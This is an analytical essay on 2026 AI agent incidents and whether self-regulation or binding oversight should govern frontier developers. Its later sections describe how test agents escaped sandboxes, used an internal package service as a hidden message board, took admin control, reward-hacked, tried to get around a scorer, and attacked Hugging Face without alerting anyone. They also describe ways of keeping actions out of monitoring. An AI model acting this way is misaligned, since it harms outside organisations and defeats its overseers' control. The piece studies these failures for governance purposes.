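The detection rate currently depends largely on the companies, although the example treats it as something a regulator can choose. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) base their case for binding oversight on this dependence in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Andrew Freedman runs the organisation Fathom.org, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University.

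They wrote in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They argued that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies "chose to tell us". Anthropic's models had broken into three companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malicious software at another. Nobody at Anthropic knew until OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search its records. No independent body would have found the break-ins, confirmed what had happened or required Anthropic to report them.

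The companies in the race therefore test their own models, decide which failures matter and choose what the public hears. Freedman and Hadfield contrast this with older industries, in which Boeing isn't the only judge of whether a new aircraft is fit to fly, drug companies don't have the last word on their clinical trials, and listed companies can't audit their own accounts. Their remedy is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. They hope this will create a profession of outside experts and, later, a market for insurance, because insurers currently have no trusted assessment to base prices on.

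Their argument is good on detection but weaker on competition. A developer with no rivals would still have reason to judge itself leniently, so the need for outside checks doesn't prove that competition caused the failures. The market they want also carries a risk: if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers have to compete for customers, and a lenient one may get more work. The licence would have to be valuable enough, and easy enough to lose, to outweigh that incentive.

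Freedman and Hadfield are too generous to OpenAI on one point. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That case became public because the victim detected the attack itself. Anthropic's case fits the argument better, since the affected companies had apparently not raised a public alarm.

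Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch write from experience working inside a frontier developer and helping whistleblowers. They were responding to the accord that the White House signed with six technology companies in September. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", commits the companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after OpenAI's president signed it, the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack.

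The commentary compares OpenAI's statements with its conduct. The company kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Turner and colleagues conclude that under voluntary rules, any developer will share what it likes and hide the rest.

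Nearly all of their evidence concerns OpenAI, which is too narrow a basis for a claim about "any developer". A company with a bad culture and no serious competitor could have behaved the same way. The record does support the narrower claim that a promise with no penalty for breaking it is a poor guide to what a company will do when keeping it becomes awkward. The release of Astra comes closest to supporting the race argument, because the company had identified the danger and went ahead anyway, but the commentary offers no evidence that it did so out of fear of a rival.

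### Objections and replies

Companies under the same market pressure don't all behave alike, so incentives alone don't determine what they do. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Earlier in the year it had held back Mythos, its model with alarming hacking ability, from February to June. On the day of the share offering, its CEO, Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

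Sceptics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy that day for unrelated reasons. A pause that investors barely notice doesn't show what the company would do if caution put it at a serious disadvantage. The Mythos delay is better evidence, because Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up a large part of a several-month lead.

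In the terms of the example, Anthropic may have a higher w than its rivals. Granting this means conceding that culture isn't just a product of incentives. But a careful lab facing a careless one can expect only 35.6, and if the race has many rounds, the careful lab has less money for each new round. Amodei doesn't rely on his own company's restraint either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his conclusion that only law can secure wide compliance.

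Another objection is that legislators can't keep up. A fine for skipping a safety step works only if somebody can say what the step is and tell whether a lab has done it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a framework that a frontier developer had put to policymakers and found that most of what it relied on didn't exist yet, including the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions to do the assessing. Freedman and Hadfield reply that the talent already exists in organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models. Both can be right, since experts can't enforce much without legal access or agreed standards. In the meantime, a law can require less technical things, such as reporting every escape from a test environment. That duty needs no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and it raises the detection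 rate straight away.

An American law also doesn't bind competitors abroad. itbb's *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* recounts that when President Trump cancelled an order that would have set up only a voluntary framework, he told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The lead is short. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, including several of the best from China, trail closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay could use up a third of that time.

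In the invented example, if the law makes one lab careful while its foreign rival skips the step, outsiders' expected loss falls from 100 to 60, so a one-sided law still prevents some harm. But the careful lab's chance of finishing first also falls, from 50 to 20 percent. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be for the foreign lab to win, which the race argument doesn't establish. A government can also apply its law to foreign models sold in its market, though it has little control over models that anybody can download. People who take the race seriously usually want an international agreement, which is much harder to get than an Act of Congress.

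Some critics think the example understates what an accident would cost the lab. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that reputation, commercial interest and the threat of lawsuits already give companies reasons to police themselves. A bad enough accident could ruin a developer. But with the other numbers unchanged, an accident would have to cost the lab more than 600 before skipping the step became unprofitable, and the whole prize for finishing first is 100. A company can't lose much more than it owns, so victims would bear the remaining losses. Insurance may not cover those losses either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI accident.

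The critics' case is stronger if skipping the step is more dangerous than the example assumes. If skipping it raised the accident risk to 20 percent instead of 5, a cost to the lab of about 126 would be enough to deter it. That is more than the prize, but a company with other assets could cover it.

An accident at one lab also harms its rivals. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News). A lab would suffer that harm however careful it was, so the prospect gives it a reason to want its rivals regulated but no reason to take more care itself. In August, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to its AI law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks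 for more regulation from California*). We would expect such requests if the race argument is right, though a large company that hoped to burden smaller competitors might make them too.

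## The case that companies can correct themselves

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for more regulation and told the public that it had begun to fix its own problems. Over the next few months, it twice stopped training its most capable models and held back one it had planned to release. Anthropic and Meta also reported slowing down, and the White House accepted promises from the industry. If developers can notice their failures and correct the causes while their rivals are still racing, their habits and incentives are easier to change than critics suppose.

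### Learning from each release

OpenAI defended iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can only practice for it by treating today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI said this was why it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019.

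OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It argues that today's model is similar enough to its successor for a developer to learn from it, that the public will find faults and misuses that laboratory tests miss, and that deployment gives society time to adapt. On this view, a developer who withholds a model loses information it needs to make the next one safe.

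The company calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in a sealed setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had made.

The argument depends on safety improving faster than the stakes rise. Suppose the first model in a series has a 30 percent chance of a serious failure, and the developer learns enough from each release to cut that chance by a third. Five releases later, the chance is about 4 percent. But if each model can also do twice as much damage as the one before, a failure is now 32 times as bad, and the expected damage has roughly quadrupled. To reduce the expected damage, the developer would have to cut the chance of failure by more than half with each release.

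OpenAI has some evidence that it can learn that quickly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it took the hardest tasks from the evaluation they had been running and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56 percent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while the newer Astra never did. That is a large improvement on a known failure, but OpenAI designed the test, and Robinson's warning about models that recognise tests applies to it.

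Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the lessons carry over so easily. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them. Some new systems may differ greatly from anything already in use. Gradual release also doesn't protect outsiders from models that are still being trained and tested, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened.

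### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI's policy team a few months earlier, praised most of the 2025 statement but objected to its account of GPT-2. He wrote that GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released it in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

He thought the company was rewriting this history in a way that made caution look foolish. In the passage Nolan quotes, he saw a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and without that evidence the company keeps releasing models. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

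The burden of proof matters because evidence about a new model is nearly always thin. A company that makes worried engineers prove danger will therefore launch, as NASA did with Challenger, while one that has to prove safety will delay.

OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its statement partly answers Brundage, since it also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. The company moved much closer to his position on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working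 towards full safety cases.

### What the companies stopped

In July, right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run these jobs fairly quickly, then reviewed them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

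Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued during the pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Known cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Delays to research | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking |
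| Its largest planned training run | Several weeks, until 28 August | Delay to later models | The same two events |
| Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Lost training time and extensive repairs | A research model's escape from its restricted environment on 20 September |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on OpenAI's list of held-back models on 18 November | A public release planned for October | Poor results in internal tests |

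OpenAI said the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. It did estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring is a large demand on a company short of computing power, and it continues after the pause ends.

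The pause itself may have cost less in sales. Chief executive Sam Altman, quoted by thezvi, said that OpenAI still expected to release great new models soon and that the slowdown affected later ones. Astra began reaching customers in early September.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as proof that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

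At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This too was a response to harm, because Anthropic had learned in July that its models had broken into three companies. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

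### How the September pause ended

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, stopped training its most capable models, and then had teams of its own agents attack the research systems.

The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company post saying that the agents had used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed the problems the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted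 training on 1 October. It reported finding no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

This is how self-correction should work. OpenAI looked for weaknesses beyond the one that had just embarrassed it and found them before restarting. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, so the repair also helped other organisations.

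But nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

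Fixing the failures that monitoring catches can also make later ones harder to detect. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens when the system catches an agent hacking during training. If OpenAI stops the attempt and continues the run, training might favour models that are better at fooling the monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

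### Expertise and speed

Some people who favour slowing down would still leave the decision to developers. One of them, the pseudonymous commentator janus, welcomed OpenAI's August pause but was wary of slowdowns through regulation. Janus wrote that the decisions should belong to people who understand what is happening and can adapt quickly.

OpenAI adapted quickly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to securing the company. They used Astra to search OpenAI's own systems for flaws and help fix them. No regulator could have done that work, and a rule written in the spring might have required defences that were obsolete by autumn.

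The interviewer asked why OpenAI, which had started a programme for powerful hacking models in February, had not used one to test the sandbox earlier. Brockman answered that older models would have found much less. He also said that engineers had built a highly secure sandbox after seeing the danger early in the year, and that the company had since gone through "a cultural change".

His answer makes it harder to blame the failure on a lack of knowledge. OpenAI knew how to build a stronger sandbox months before the break-in, but its agents escaped from a weaker one. Brockman admitted elsewhere that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). Its staff misjudged those capabilities despite being the best-informed people in the field.

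Companies do not have all the expertise. METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI had missed, although outsiders depend on a developer for access. Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them choose technical measures, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone whether those measures are sufficient.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

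Courts can't enforce any of this, but the White House got commitments from six rivals in an afternoon while Congress was still debating its bills. A shared promise also partly answers the argument about competition, because a company that pays for an auditor is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals pay for one too.

A promise alone doesn't reduce what a racing lab gains by skipping a safety step, but the accord can still deter the lab if breaking the promise would do enough damage to its reputation or lose it enough customers or government contracts. Like a fine, that harm comes only if somebody finds out.

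A company that makes a voluntary promise also decides when it has kept it, and OpenAI gave an early indication of how companies might interpret such promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some internal models and records, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gave the company credit for acting without being forced to. But he and the researchers who spoke to Boise State Public Radio for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the access much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, which it expects to deepen.

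### Whether existing liability is enough

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds that existing civil and criminal liability is sufficient. On this view, developers don't need a special AI law to make them careful, because breaking into computers is already illegal and a business that carelessly injures someone can already expect a lawsuit. Courts can apply existing law to failures that legislators didn't foresee, and companies that take good precautions don't have to file paperwork to prove it.

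In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. The case shows that a state can sue a developer without waiting for Congress. If California wins substantial damages or forces changes in how OpenAI works, Huang's position will look much stronger.

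This correction would still be slow. California sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years, during which OpenAI may release many more models. Criminal law fits these cases badly because it usually depends on what a person intended or knew, and here an agent chose the target. Many victims may also never learn that they have a claim. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that much potential litigation depends on the defendant's own searches. Huang's argument therefore works only if companies have at least a duty to notify victims and face a penalty for staying silent.

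Liability also isn't quite self-correction, because a company that becomes careful for fear of lawsuits is responding to law, even if the law is an old one.

### Pausing before harm and after it

A company that stops a risky activity after a public disaster may only be limiting the damage to itself. Stopping beforehand is harder, because managers have to accept a definite loss to avoid one that might never happen, and if they are right, nothing visible happens to show it.

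OpenAI's August pause came only after the Hugging Face breach, when harm had already become public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because its own evaluations suggested on 7 August that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Because the scandal and the evaluations came within a few weeks of each other, nobody can tell whether the evaluations alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

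The September pause is better evidence that companies can correct themselves. A model had already escaped, but OpenAI stopped before the public knew and without waiting for another company to report a break-in. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted on test results before any release. Both decisions came while the company was under intense scrutiny, so they show that it can act early when people are watching, but not that it would do so otherwise.

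Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, attributed the August pause to self-interest rather than enlightened leadership. A developer doesn't want models that attack its systems, sabotage their own usefulness and expose it to lawsuits. Saxe found this explanation reassuring because a system that relies on self-interest doesn't need unusually good people.

thezvi replied that OpenAI had for a long time taken less care than even its selfish interests required, and was now moving towards that level. He still gave it credit, since a company that won't stop when stopping is cheap is unlikely to do so when it is expensive. He also pointed out that developers abandon or rewind training runs for ordinary reasons, as Anthropic did with part of the training of Mythos after a serious mistake.

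Saxe's explanation covers only dangers that also hurt the developer. A model that cheats on its tasks is a bad product, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it. The maker has much less reason to stop if a model works well for paying customers but adds a small risk of catastrophe for everyone else, and no pause in 2026 involved such a model.

### What a self-correcting company would show

A company that corrects itself should find most of its serious incidents before outsiders do. It should disclose them promptly, including those no journalist has asked about, and the same kind of failure should become rarer. OpenAI's record on these points is mixed.

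Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did, but OpenAI caught the September escape itself, and its agents found further flaws during the pause. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on 16 September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that OpenAI had published six more cases and was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. However, Turner and colleagues found that the company had kept at least one later incident quiet for weeks.

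The record is weakest on preventing repeat failures. OpenAI spent August strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, but a model got through them on 20 September. The model used a new route and apparently did much less harm than before, so this wasn't a simple repeat. But OpenAI could have discovered in August that its automatic shutdown was faulty, without predicting how a model would escape.

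Every quarter, developers could publish the share of serious incidents they found before anyone else did, the number of days they took to tell the victims, and how often a failure recurred after they had declared it fixed. Outsiders could check a sample against the original logs. These measures would be more useful than a raw count of incidents, which would penalise careful monitoring. Developers could also write down in advance which test results would make them stop, so that a later pause would show them keeping to a limit they had set before they knew what they would lose by stopping.

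## What the 2026 agent incidents show about causes

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented of the year's failures, so it is a good test of whether culture, competition or technical difficulty was to blame. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research did the investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

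### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI tested how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, built for customers, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. It also let some agents work on an exercise for far longer than its products allow.

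Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with each other came from that group. When an agent couldn't find the intended solution, it tried other approaches, and Artifactory was one of the few things it could reach.

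OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them used Artifactory as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their logs and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around. Keeping the solutions off the internet would have removed much of the temptation if OpenAI is right, but would have made little difference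 if METR is. In that case, OpenAI needed to deal with the impossible exercises.

### Six weeks of warnings

An agent first posted on the service on 12 May, during a training run, to ask for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account what the team did next.

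On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory and the service went down late on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the service again. They were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July.

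OpenAI staff found the agents' messages on 27 June, and another team had seen some in May. But the company admits that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Axios summed up the report by writing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one have different causes. Better monitoring would help with signs nobody saw, but on 27 June people reviewed what the monitoring had found and let the test continue.

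### Who found out, and who told whom

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company didn't yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

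Critics point out that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after its victim had. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the delay came from ignorance rather than secrecy, because the company went public about a day after making the connection. That reflects better on its honesty than secrecy would, but worse on its control. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came six days after the intrusion ended and was about a different attack.

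The public account kept changing afterwards. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services. He doesn't consider such corrections a failure of disclosure, as long as companies date them and explain what changed.

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which left out the events of May, and METR didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

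A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. The limits matter for any argument about causes because METR checked what the agents did, but no outsider on its team checked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July.

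### Was the problem too hard?

Some of what went wrong would have been hard for any company to foresee. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that its maker hadn't known about, and OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

Training had also gone wrong in ways that OpenAI understood only later. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded, which made that kind of cheating more likely in future. When OpenAI searched its records after the break-in, it found that agents in one training run had probed the systems around them more often as training went on. OpenAI wrote that some form of this cheating occurs in every current frontier language model. If so, every frontier developer faces the problem, whatever its culture.

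The agents' written reasoning shows that their training was unreliable. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but most continued. Few considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

OpenAI left the agents with access to a shared service that they had already taken over once, and technical difficulty doesn't explain why. On 5 July, it already knew how to cut off the sandboxes' outbound network access and block Artifactory, but it did neither until 20 July. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment. OpenAI was also already monitoring its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff and paid less attention to research tests. The company estimates that its present monitoring would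 have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

A commentary from the VCU Wilder School, a public affairs school in Virginia, similarly argues that the failure is more damning because designing a system on the assumption that some part of it will misbehave is a familiar problem in cybersecurity.

OpenAI can fairly answer that hindsight makes the right choice look obvious. Some tests need outside software, and cutting every connection would have slowed or stopped them. OpenAI wrote that its controls had balanced security and usefulness given what it understood of the threat at the time. That is a reasonable defence of the original design but a weaker defence of the restart, because by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of the service.

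### Had staff got used to the danger?

The decision of 27 June resembles normalisation of deviance, the process that led NASA to accept damaged O-rings. Those who made the June decision had investigated a warning and concluded that work could continue. A similar warning had appeared a month before.

The resemblance is incomplete, though. NASA managers waived an existing rule that required a dependable backup seal, whereas OpenAI seems to have had no equivalent rule. It started developing a scale only after the break-in, to set out which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report upwards and how the company should respond to each. If there was no earlier limit, nobody can show that OpenAI loosened it.

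The response on 5 July doesn't fit the theory well either. People who have stopped seeing a danger don't usually take a major service offline and rebuild it overnight. OpenAI's staff took the compromise seriously, but they apparently treated it as a software fault they could patch, rather than as evidence that the same models would look for another flaw, as the models then did.

OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that agents' behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and that responding can take several specialist teams. This is partly a structural fault. The company has promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July. A cultural fault may have caused the structural one, since a company that expected its models to be dangerous would probably have settled those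 questions before switching off their safeguards. But this inference comes close to blaming culture for everything, and OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons.

### The pressure to release

The most direct evidence of time pressure comes from two OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the two emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

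If this is accurate, it supports the incentives explanation and weakens the normalisation one, because the employees were still alarmed. The urgency also seems to have continued after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington in the week of 28 July to push for the speedy release of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face.

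OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. He didn't dispute the emails in the reply that Frenkel and colleagues published.

The emails don't show that a launch date caused the break-in. They were written months before it, and nothing in the article connects them to the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. The research model that did most of the hacking was never going to be released, so no launch depended on knowing how well it could hack. This makes pressure to ship a weaker explanation than it first appears, though a launch may still have mattered because OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol too. Researchers who want to keep up with rivals can also be in a hurry without a product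 to sell.

The same article also gives evidence about norms that has little to do with launches. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private conversations. Their report stalled until one of them, Patrick Wardle, directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

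Reading a bug report doesn't delay a model by weeks, so a company that treats one as a nuisance probably has bad habits as well as bad incentives. The September case is more troubling because it came after the break-in, when OpenAI was publicly promising to improve. Still, OpenAI did fix the flaws, and two cases are a small sample, since any company that receives many such reports will mishandle some of them.

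Joshua Saxe, who had attributed OpenAI's August pause to self-interest, told the Times that the company's security was about what he would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". His explanation combines growth, priorities and rivalry. He runs the technical side of a company that sells AI security, so he benefits if developers think their own security is poor.

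### The other developers

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, which happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and malicious software ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to detect its incidents. Its breaches may have gone unnoticed for up to three months, while OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack within about ten days of the attack's start. Anthropic looks better on disclosure because it reported its breaches without a victim going public first. Anyone ranking the two companies' cultures from these cases would have to decide whether detection speed or disclosure matters more.

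According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also revealed that their most advanced models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. The table lists these cases alongside the main decisions at OpenAI.

| Case | Immediate technical fault | Decision or omission behind it | Evidence that time pressure or norms played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
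| OpenAI, 26 May | A flaw in Artifactory let agents reach the internet | A team noticed, but incident-response leaders still didn't know about the message board in early July | OpenAI began setting rules for reporting such behaviour upwards only after the break-in |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Agents used Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network | On-call staff let the test continue | A similar warning had appeared a month earlier; OpenAI gives no reason for the decision |
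| OpenAI, 7 July | The rebuilt service had another flaw that nobody knew about | OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of the service | Employees say executives had earlier put speed ahead of better monitoring |
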